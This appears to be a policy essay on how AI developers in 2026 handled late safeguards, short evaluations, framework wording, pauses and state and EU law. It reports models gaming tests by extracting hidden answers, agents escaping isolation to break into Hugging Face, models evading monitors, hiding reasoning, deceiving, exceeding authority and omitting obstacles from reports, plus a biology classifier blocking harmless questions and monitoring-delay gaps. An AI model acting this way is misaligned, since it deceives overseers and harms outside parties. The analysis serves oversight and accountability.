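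Even good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate how long software tasks could get, in human working time, before the model failed half of them. But the model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400. METR still concluded, from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Another week of the same tests would probably not have helped much.

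The timing of a test also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, which Altman had promised on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's pilot was to last four months, far longer than any test in the table. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might keep Apollo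 from reaching a definite conclusion.

### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also declare a model ready by deciding that a required step doesn't apply. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research.

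The framework has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. The requirement therefore applies to use inside OpenAI and can begin before any release.

OpenAI said in the system card that this wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy does appear in the same row of the table, but in the column that describes the risk.

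A separate table in the framework gives OpenAI some support, but it doesn't show that the cybersecurity rule had a hidden condition. The table suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any area. This requirement might seem unnecessary if being High in cybersecurity already triggered the safeguards, but it would still be needed for a model that was High only in biology.

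The critics have the better case on the wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it hadn't followed it. OpenAI published its clarification when it released the model.

Even on the critics' reading, a lack of autonomy could have been a defence, which narrows the disagreement. The framework lists it among the claims a developer can use to argue that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. On the critics' reading, OpenAI would have had to make that argument in a safeguards report and show its evidence, whereas on its own reading it needed no such report.

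OpenAI would have had difficulty writing a safeguards report on internal risks. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not have been adequate for such a report. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its conclusion that the model lacked this ability had some support, as Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. However, OpenAI also wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

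OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it kept a safety margin by treating the model as High. It couldn't measure autonomy reliably either, but there it used up some of its margin by treating the lack of firm evidence as a reason to require less.

OpenAI denied breaking its framework or the California law that requires companies to follow their frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. The attack showed that OpenAI was right to worry about models inside the company, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

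### Forty-two days with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company published a discussion of the model's risks on 7 April, 42 days later. RSP 3.0 gives Anthropic 30 days to publish such a discussion for some internal models, so the company appears to have been 12 days late.

But the 30 days don't start when staff begin to use the model. They start when Anthropic determines that the model is "in scope", meaning that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. The wait for a risk discussion therefore has two parts:

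days until publication = days until the determination + days from then to publication

RSP 3.0 limits only the second part. If Anthropic made the determination on the first day, the discussion was due in late March. If it did so on or after 8 March, publication on 7 April was on time. If it never found the model in scope, this rule set no deadline.

RSP 3.0 starts the clock when Anthropic makes a determination, but it has a flaw, since it sets no date by which Anthropic has to make one. Starting the clock then makes some sense, because a company can't explain a risk before recognizing it. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post analysing the case, proposes that the company decide before staff start using a model. Some of the relevant tests check whether a model might sabotage its developer, so they are most useful before the model has the chance to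 do so.

It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview was in scope. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This would count as a significant additional risk if "significant" describes the increase, but perhaps not if the risk itself must also be large. The policy automatically includes models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but that may not have been fully autonomous research. According to the post, this part of the case could be argued either way.

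The author thought a second charge was stronger. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of the risks, with no 30-day allowance. Some of its partners, including several of the world's largest technology companies, had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so the discussion was late if this counted as public deployment.

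Anthropic cited the public-deployment rule in its system card to explain why it was publishing. If giving the model to more than 40 additional organisations in April counted as public deployment, it is hard to see why giving it to the first partners didn't. A commenter objected that a deployment is public only if members of the public can use the model, which they couldn't in this case, and thought the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier plan for a general release.

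The public evidence doesn't establish a breach of the 30-day rule, because Anthropic hasn't said whether or when it made the determination. The argument about the partners is stronger, but it depends on a term that the policy doesn't define. RSP 3.1 reworded the test for internal models on 2 April, after the earliest possible deadline, so the new wording can't excuse a breach of the old rule.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

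Medicine has a long record of releases and later harms, which AI lacks. Since 1992, the US drug regulator, the FDA, has worked to deadlines it agreed with drug companies in exchange for fees. A standard review should now take no more than ten months. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine of whether drugs approved just before these deadlines turned out to be less safe.

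They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all others, whether approved earlier in the review, after the deadline or after a second round. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and corrected results.

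| Source and outcome | Approved just before a deadline | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, severe safety problem | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected study, severe safety problem | 15% | 5% |
| FDA, withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| FDA, new boxed warning | 11.4% | 8.4% |

The corrected study covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others. The differences in the FDA's figures are in the same direction, but neither is statistically significant. If deadlines had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about 19% of the time for withdrawals and 40% for warnings.

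The FDA reported the two outcomes separately, which makes a pattern harder to detect. Combining them from its list of drugs, and counting each drug once, shows problems with 13 of the 88 deadline drugs (15%) and 23 of the 226 others (10%). The two sides therefore agree about the drugs approved near a deadline, but disagree about how many of the others had problems. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings but said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch". The risk for deadline drugs may be three times that for the others, or it may be only about 50% higher, which could easily be due to chance.

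The drugs approved near a deadline had not had the shortest reviews. A standard drug approved in month ten got more time than one approved in month seven, yet only the first counts as a deadline approval. Of the drugs later withdrawn, the FDA had approved one in less than three weeks and another after 29 months, neither near its deadline. The study gives reason to suspect that the problem is ending a review because the date has arrived. That isn't certain, because reviewers may take longest over drugs that raise difficult questions, and those drugs might have more problems whatever the deadline.

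For AI, this suggests that a short test is a poor warning sign by itself. Three days may be enough if the evaluator has tests prepared and the model has changed little. Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 is more worrying, because Apollo could name work it hadn't done by launch.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The FDA is independent of drug companies and can refuse a drug, whereas an AI developer sets its own release date and usually makes the final decision on release. The developer could therefore move the date more easily than the FDA could, but no outsider can force it to. Drugs also stay on the market for years, long enough for rare side effects to appear, while a developer may replace an AI model within months.

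There are also far fewer AI models. Researchers would need about 137 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 5% at the usual level of statistical significance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI together make around 31 major releases a year, at the rates estimated earlier, so collecting enough releases would take about nine years. Researchers would also need an agreed way to record harm, and none exists for AI.

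### How to tell a short test from a bad one

Researchers wouldn't have to wait nine years, or for an accident, if developers let evaluators finish their tests after a release. Suppose METR tests a model for two weeks before launch and reaches a conclusion, then spends another four weeks on exactly the same version. Each release would provide one such comparison. If the longer test almost never changes the conclusion, two weeks is enough, but if it often uncovers dangerous abilities that the shorter one missed, models are being released too early.

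The evaluator would need to spend the extra weeks on tests it had planned but not run, since repeating the original tests would only confirm what they could already detect. Developers could help by publishing which tests they planned before launch, which they dropped, and when testers found each serious problem. If testers found most of the problems in the first few days and none in the last week, another week would probably add little. If they were still finding problems on the last day, the testing was too short, even if it lasted for months.

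## Do developers wait when safeguards are late?

A developer whose safeguards are late can hold the model back instead of rewriting a rule or cutting a test short. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, for roughly four weeks to two months. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether competition makes waiting impossible, but it is hard to establish how long each company waited and why.

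### The 63 days before Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only selected organisations use it, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. According to Axios, the company thought existing safeguards were insufficient for a general release and said wider access would depend on whether it could build better ones. In later tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

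On 9 June, 63 days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The public's wait for this level of ability was 105 days if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. These figures do not exactly measure the delay in releasing a single model, because Fable 5 was newer and more capable than Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic still offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two differ in their safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 for risky help with hacking, biology or chemistry, classifiers route the request to a weaker model.

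The biology classifier was still very crude at launch. Anthropic explained in August that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". A developer can thus release on time with a safeguard that blocks far too much and refine it afterwards, an option missing from the month-11 example. In the meantime, people with harmless questions about their symptoms or lab results get a weaker model's answer. As long as the crude classifier catches nearly everything dangerous, the release produces little exposure.

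On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier by rewriting its rules with advice from experts and retraining it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests going to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks just in case, so this change reduced the margin. The margin is there to cover the classifier's mistakes, so reducing it was reasonable if the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests, and it kept blocking professional research on subjects such as viruses and toxins. But its announcement gives no figure for how many dangerous requests each version missed, and outsiders would need that figure to know whether protection had weakened.

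### The Hugging Face incident and the two-week pause

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July 2026, during an internal test of its agents' ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target that company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that they also built their own message board.

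OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to this kind of work. It had focused its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. So a safeguard can be ready in time for a release but too late for the development before it.

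OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

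OpenAI described the two-week pause and its response to the Critical threshold in the same announcement on 18 August, so the two are easy to confuse. It also told reporters that day that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. But in its account of 1 September, OpenAI said the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. The slowdown had also begun before the threshold finding became public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The pause is therefore evidence that an embarrassing accident can make a developer stop, but not that a threshold can.

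### Twenty-eight days with Astra

Astra, which was not involved in the attack, gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it paused or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | It can't rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Pauses Astra work that falls short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | It needs a broader approach than its current framework | Keeps many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
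| 28 August | The new requirements for the large run are in place | Restarts that run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | – | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the first finding came after only a few days of tests. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. By September the evidence was strong. Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer, and in another test it had found and exploited two previously unreported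 flaws.

OpenAI took 28 days to go from the first finding to the first release, but the threshold probably didn't cause all of that delay. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had planned to delay the release, though the company had not published an earlier date to compare with. If Astra had been ready to launch on 6 August, the threshold delayed it by the full 28 days. If it still needed three weeks of ordinary testing, about as long as METR spent on GPT-5, the threshold added only 7 of the 28 days. The two-week training pause may also have set Astra back. Most customers waited a few days longer than the first organisations.

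OpenAI used the time to add or strengthen several protections.

| Safeguard | Reported result or cost |
|---|---|
| Sealed environments for code written by models, with less access to the internet | "Great cost and delays" to research, together with other security work |
| Encryption and stricter access controls for saved copies of Astra | No separate cost reported |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, inside the company and for customers | About 20% extra computing power on the internal work it monitors |
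| Alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and a period of restricted use | Some work paused until it complied |
| Training to refuse harmful hacking requests | Astra refused 91.5% in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship |
| Advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers first | Interruptions to some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security |

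The monitoring has a weakness in its timing. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system noticing something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 more minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. That could leave an agent running for about an hour, roughly twice as long as Mythos needed to write its Windows exploit. (The version for customers can stop suspicious activity automatically.)

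Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Much of the monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that Astra is less likely to misbehave. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. (The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, put Sol's figure at 48%.) Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

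### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the company did not stop all work on Astra. It paused the parts that fell short of its new security requirements and continued smaller-scale training and tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* observed that this was narrower than the word "pause" implies.

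Whether this broke the rule depends on when the halt should have begun and when OpenAI specified the standard. On 7 August, OpenAI listed the kinds of security controls it was adding. On 18 August, it wrote that it had defined stronger requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, but gave no date. On 1 September, it set out more fully what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve. They must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems, and quickly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself.

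If the list of 7 August counts as a specification, OpenAI met the condition within a day of its first finding and hardly had to halt. If only the September version counts, Astra had no specified standard for 26 days, and some development continued throughout. However, the rule applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI didn't formally conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September. It published the fuller standard and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient in the same document, so if the rule applied only from that formal conclusion, OpenAI never had to halt.

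Another problem is that the rule ends the halt once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which a company can do long before it can build them. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A selective pause fits that instruction much better than it fits an order to halt.

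OpenAI had expected to settle these questions in advance. In April 2025, it wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document "before reaching such a level with any model". Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated the framework. OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, and on 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. When it launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, it still rated models against the High and Critical thresholds.

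### A costly delay or a late standard?

One reading of the Astra case is that the threshold worked. OpenAI acted while it was still uncertain, instead of arguing that the early results were ambiguous. It told the public within a day, kept its largest training run on hold for at least three weeks after the finding, and accepted an expensive monitoring system. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that this matters more than a delay of any fixed length.

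The other reading is that the lead time was already gone. The capability arrived by 6 August, and OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, at least 26 days later. OpenAI also wrote the standard when it already knew what Astra could do and how well the new safeguards were performing. A developer in that position can set a standard that its model will pass, perhaps without meaning to.

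Isolating test environments and encrypting saved models were not new ideas, though a defender of the repair view could argue that nobody could have written a good standard in 2023, or even in April 2025. OpenAI did learn from Hugging Face that its monitoring had to cover internal tests. But it had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so it had six months' warning that Critical might be next. It used that time well to strengthen protection against misuse, which it says it improved with every launch. That probably explains why four weeks were enough to finish the job. It did less to prepare for misaligned behaviour inside the company, having decided in February that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no special safeguards against that danger.

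Both readings are partly right. The threshold made OpenAI act before releasing Astra, which is more than critics of voluntary frameworks might have expected. But it didn't make the company prepare early enough, and early preparation is the purpose of a lead time. How OpenAI organises this work is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

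### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, 25 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

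OpenAI shelved a new model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first. OpenAI could not fix this by adding another monitor, because the missing safeguard was the model's own behaviour. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release.

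This was a stronger step than the Astra delay, because OpenAI gave up on a release instead of postponing it. But two things made it easier. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, which beat the leading models from Anthropic and Google on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published, and the race models suggest that a developer keeps more margin when it is ahead. Deception also makes a model a worse product, since few customers want an agent that misleads them about its work or does things they didn't authorise. Restraint is harder when a model is dangerous mainly to outsiders, as a skilled hacking tool is, so the Astra delay is better evidence in that respect, even though it lasted only a few weeks.

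GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. The public results don't show how much OpenAI had fixed, because the main comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model. In those comparisons, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak, and responded by adjusting what it would refuse. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), stricter protections against hacking might hinder some legitimate security research.

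GPT-6.2 Astra therefore seems to have passed a standard close to the one GPT-6 Astra passed in September, with a somewhat worse result on one form of deception. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because stronger models are harder to test and need to be safer. If OpenAI published the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, outsiders could see whether GPT-6.2 Astra was much better or had only just passed.

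### What rivals did in the meantime

No rival publicly matched OpenAI's pause in August. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI announced its finding, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts depend on how much the institute tested each model, so they don't establish that Anthropic should have paused, but they make it harder to argue that only OpenAI had a reason to.

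OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models while it waited. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that Astra came out, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals' releases. The competitive argument predicts that a developer will give in under roughly these conditions, but OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September.

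Waiting may have had some commercial benefits for OpenAI. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently gone, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor. If Freedman is right, a short delay can set a developer back less than it seems to, because losing researchers also slows a developer down. He thought how long such pauses last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned.

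After the cancellation in September, OpenAI went without a new top model for 50 more days, but it had other new models to sell throughout. It had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, and its *Deployment safety* page lists updates to both in October, as well as a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. By 10 November, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Rules and discretion

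The written frameworks explain only part of what the companies did.

| Case | Closest written rule | What the company decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | None of the four thresholds in RSP 3.0 covers hacking | Whether to restrict access, and which safeguards would justify a wider release |
| GPT-6 Astra | The Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Which work to pause, what the standard should be and when Astra met it |
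| GPT-6.1 Astra | One possible argument for safety is that a model shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception | Where to set the bar, and whether to cancel the model |

A published threshold clearly started the process only in the Astra case. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after removing its general promise to pause, although no threshold in its policy at the time required the restriction. Its activation of ASL-3 in 2025 and the delay of at least six weeks that it announced in November 2026 were also precautionary. These decisions support Karnofsky's earlier argument that a developer can behave carefully without a rule that forces it to stop.

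These delays are less reassuring about whether developers will wait next time. A company that waits at its own discretion can also decide not to wait, and outsiders could not then say it had broken a rule. Most of the delays were also short, and none came close to the years that Karnofsky thought state-proof security might require.

These are also the cases that the companies chose to announce. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic visibly held back or cancelled only a handful of their many releases. Most of the others may have needed no delay, because their safeguards were ready or the models weren't dangerous enough to require new ones. To learn how often developers wait when they should, researchers would also have to count the models released with an unfinished safeguard, which developers have little reason to publicise.

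## Can law or internal change control hold a margin?

California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to manage severe risks under a written safety framework, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The authorities can fine developers that break the rules. But each developer writes its own framework and may rewrite it, so these laws protect a margin only if they also make it hard for a developer to loosen its framework when doing so is convenient.

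### What the law requires when a framework changes

The California law *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

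A developer could therefore loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. It wouldn't need anyone's permission. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so a developer might decide that a change to a footnote doesn't count. Anthropic made a change of that kind in May 2025, when it excluded more insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security. It published the change and its reasons immediately, which is more than SB 53 would have required.

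New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 30-day rule in almost the same words. It is slightly stricter elsewhere, because developers must describe their practices "in detail" and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules on what they report, including when they send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to learn of changes sooner, but the act doesn't let it veto them. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

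The EU's AI Act obliges developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models, and a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, gives them a way to demonstrate compliance. The code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires a changelog that explains how and why each version of a developer's safety framework differs from the last. The developer must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

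| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the changed framework | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Explanation required | A justification | A justification | A changelog saying how and why |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 5 business days after confirmation |
| Prior approval | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

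The American fines are tiny compared with Anthropic's income, which in the third quarter of 2026 came in at a rate of about $1 million every eight minutes. California and New York had both considered higher fines. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records a late cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes reductions from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' turnover for a company of any size, which could plausibly affect a release decision.

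### The margin and the forecast in the EU code

The EU code is the only one of the three texts that requires a safety margin. When a developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must allow for three possibilities: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. The developer must also describe the margin in a report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. But the margin is one of risk, and the code doesn't convert it into weeks or set a minimum size.

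The code also requires a developer to estimate, for each risk it divides into tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer must explain its assumptions. It must also define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached and describe in general terms which safeguards each tier will need.

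Together these rules supply two parts of the month-12 plan, the date the capability is expected and the protection that should be in place when it arrives. The code has no rule on when work must start. But if a regulator knows that a developer expects the next tier in month 12 and that the safeguard takes six months to build, it can ask in month 7 why work hasn't started.

Outsiders can't easily do the same, because the forecasts don't have to be public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of what the company does under the code, mentions "appropriate safety margins" but gives no dates for the next tiers. The AI Office may have those dates in the full version.

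CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter goes far beyond what developers did before, and that its benefit depends on how widely they adopt it. A developer has to fix its risk tiers in advance, which makes it harder to decide at the last moment that a risk is tolerable. But the developer also chooses where the tiers lie, so in this respect the chapter does less than it seems to.

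### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026, and New York's law hasn't taken effect, so most enforcement has been in California.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, called a mistake. The law's definitions help explain the gap. Most of the incidents developers must report involve death or injury, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and breaking into another company's computers can do far less harm than that.

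California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, and Bonta sued the company on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit is the strongest legal response so far to a safeguard that wasn't ready. But it concerns protection during development, and a victory for the state might not settle how far a developer can loosen its own framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been a clearer test of that question.

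### Do fines encourage vaguer promises?

If the state can fine a developer for breaking its own rules, the easiest way to comply is to write rules that are hard to break. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing for every model breaks its rules if it tests one for only three weeks, while a developer that promises "appropriate" testing probably doesn't, even if it tests for three days. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, told Fortune that the law requires little more than adopting a plan of your choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed".

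Of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* is the one that counts under SB 53. The top of its three cyber capability tiers closely resembles the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but it omits that framework's rule to halt further development at that point. It commits OpenAI only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. So if OpenAI broke the halt rule, the state might be unable to fine it for violating the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

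OpenAI also says it keeps two documents because the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions and doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the laws. SB 53 still applies in part to the Preparedness Framework, because the law forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

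There are two decent replies to the objection. First, frameworks were vague before anyone could fine a developer for breaking them, as the 2025 assessment of twelve of them found, so the laws can't have caused most of the vagueness. Second, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. A government that fixes detailed requirements too early may entrench bad ones. The report treats the right level of detail in a framework as one of the choices California still has to make.

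I find the second reply more persuasive, but it depends on regulators asking for detail. The EU code is the strictest on this, because it requires measurable tiers and "state-of-the-art" frameworks. A developer that replaced a number with the word "appropriate" would have to explain why in the changelog.

### Approval inside the company

Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board. The trust's power over outside reviews, added in version 3.2, stops management from picking only friendly reviewers. According to Anthropic, the same version requires the company to brief the trust regularly. But the trust reviews the company's own account of its risks and has no separate veto over a looser threshold. If it objected strongly enough, its main recourse would be to replace directors, which is a drastic response to a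 small change in the policy.

OpenAI's procedure for updating its legal framework is weaker as written. Several senior staff can propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. The company presents material changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which falls short of requiring their consent. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons.

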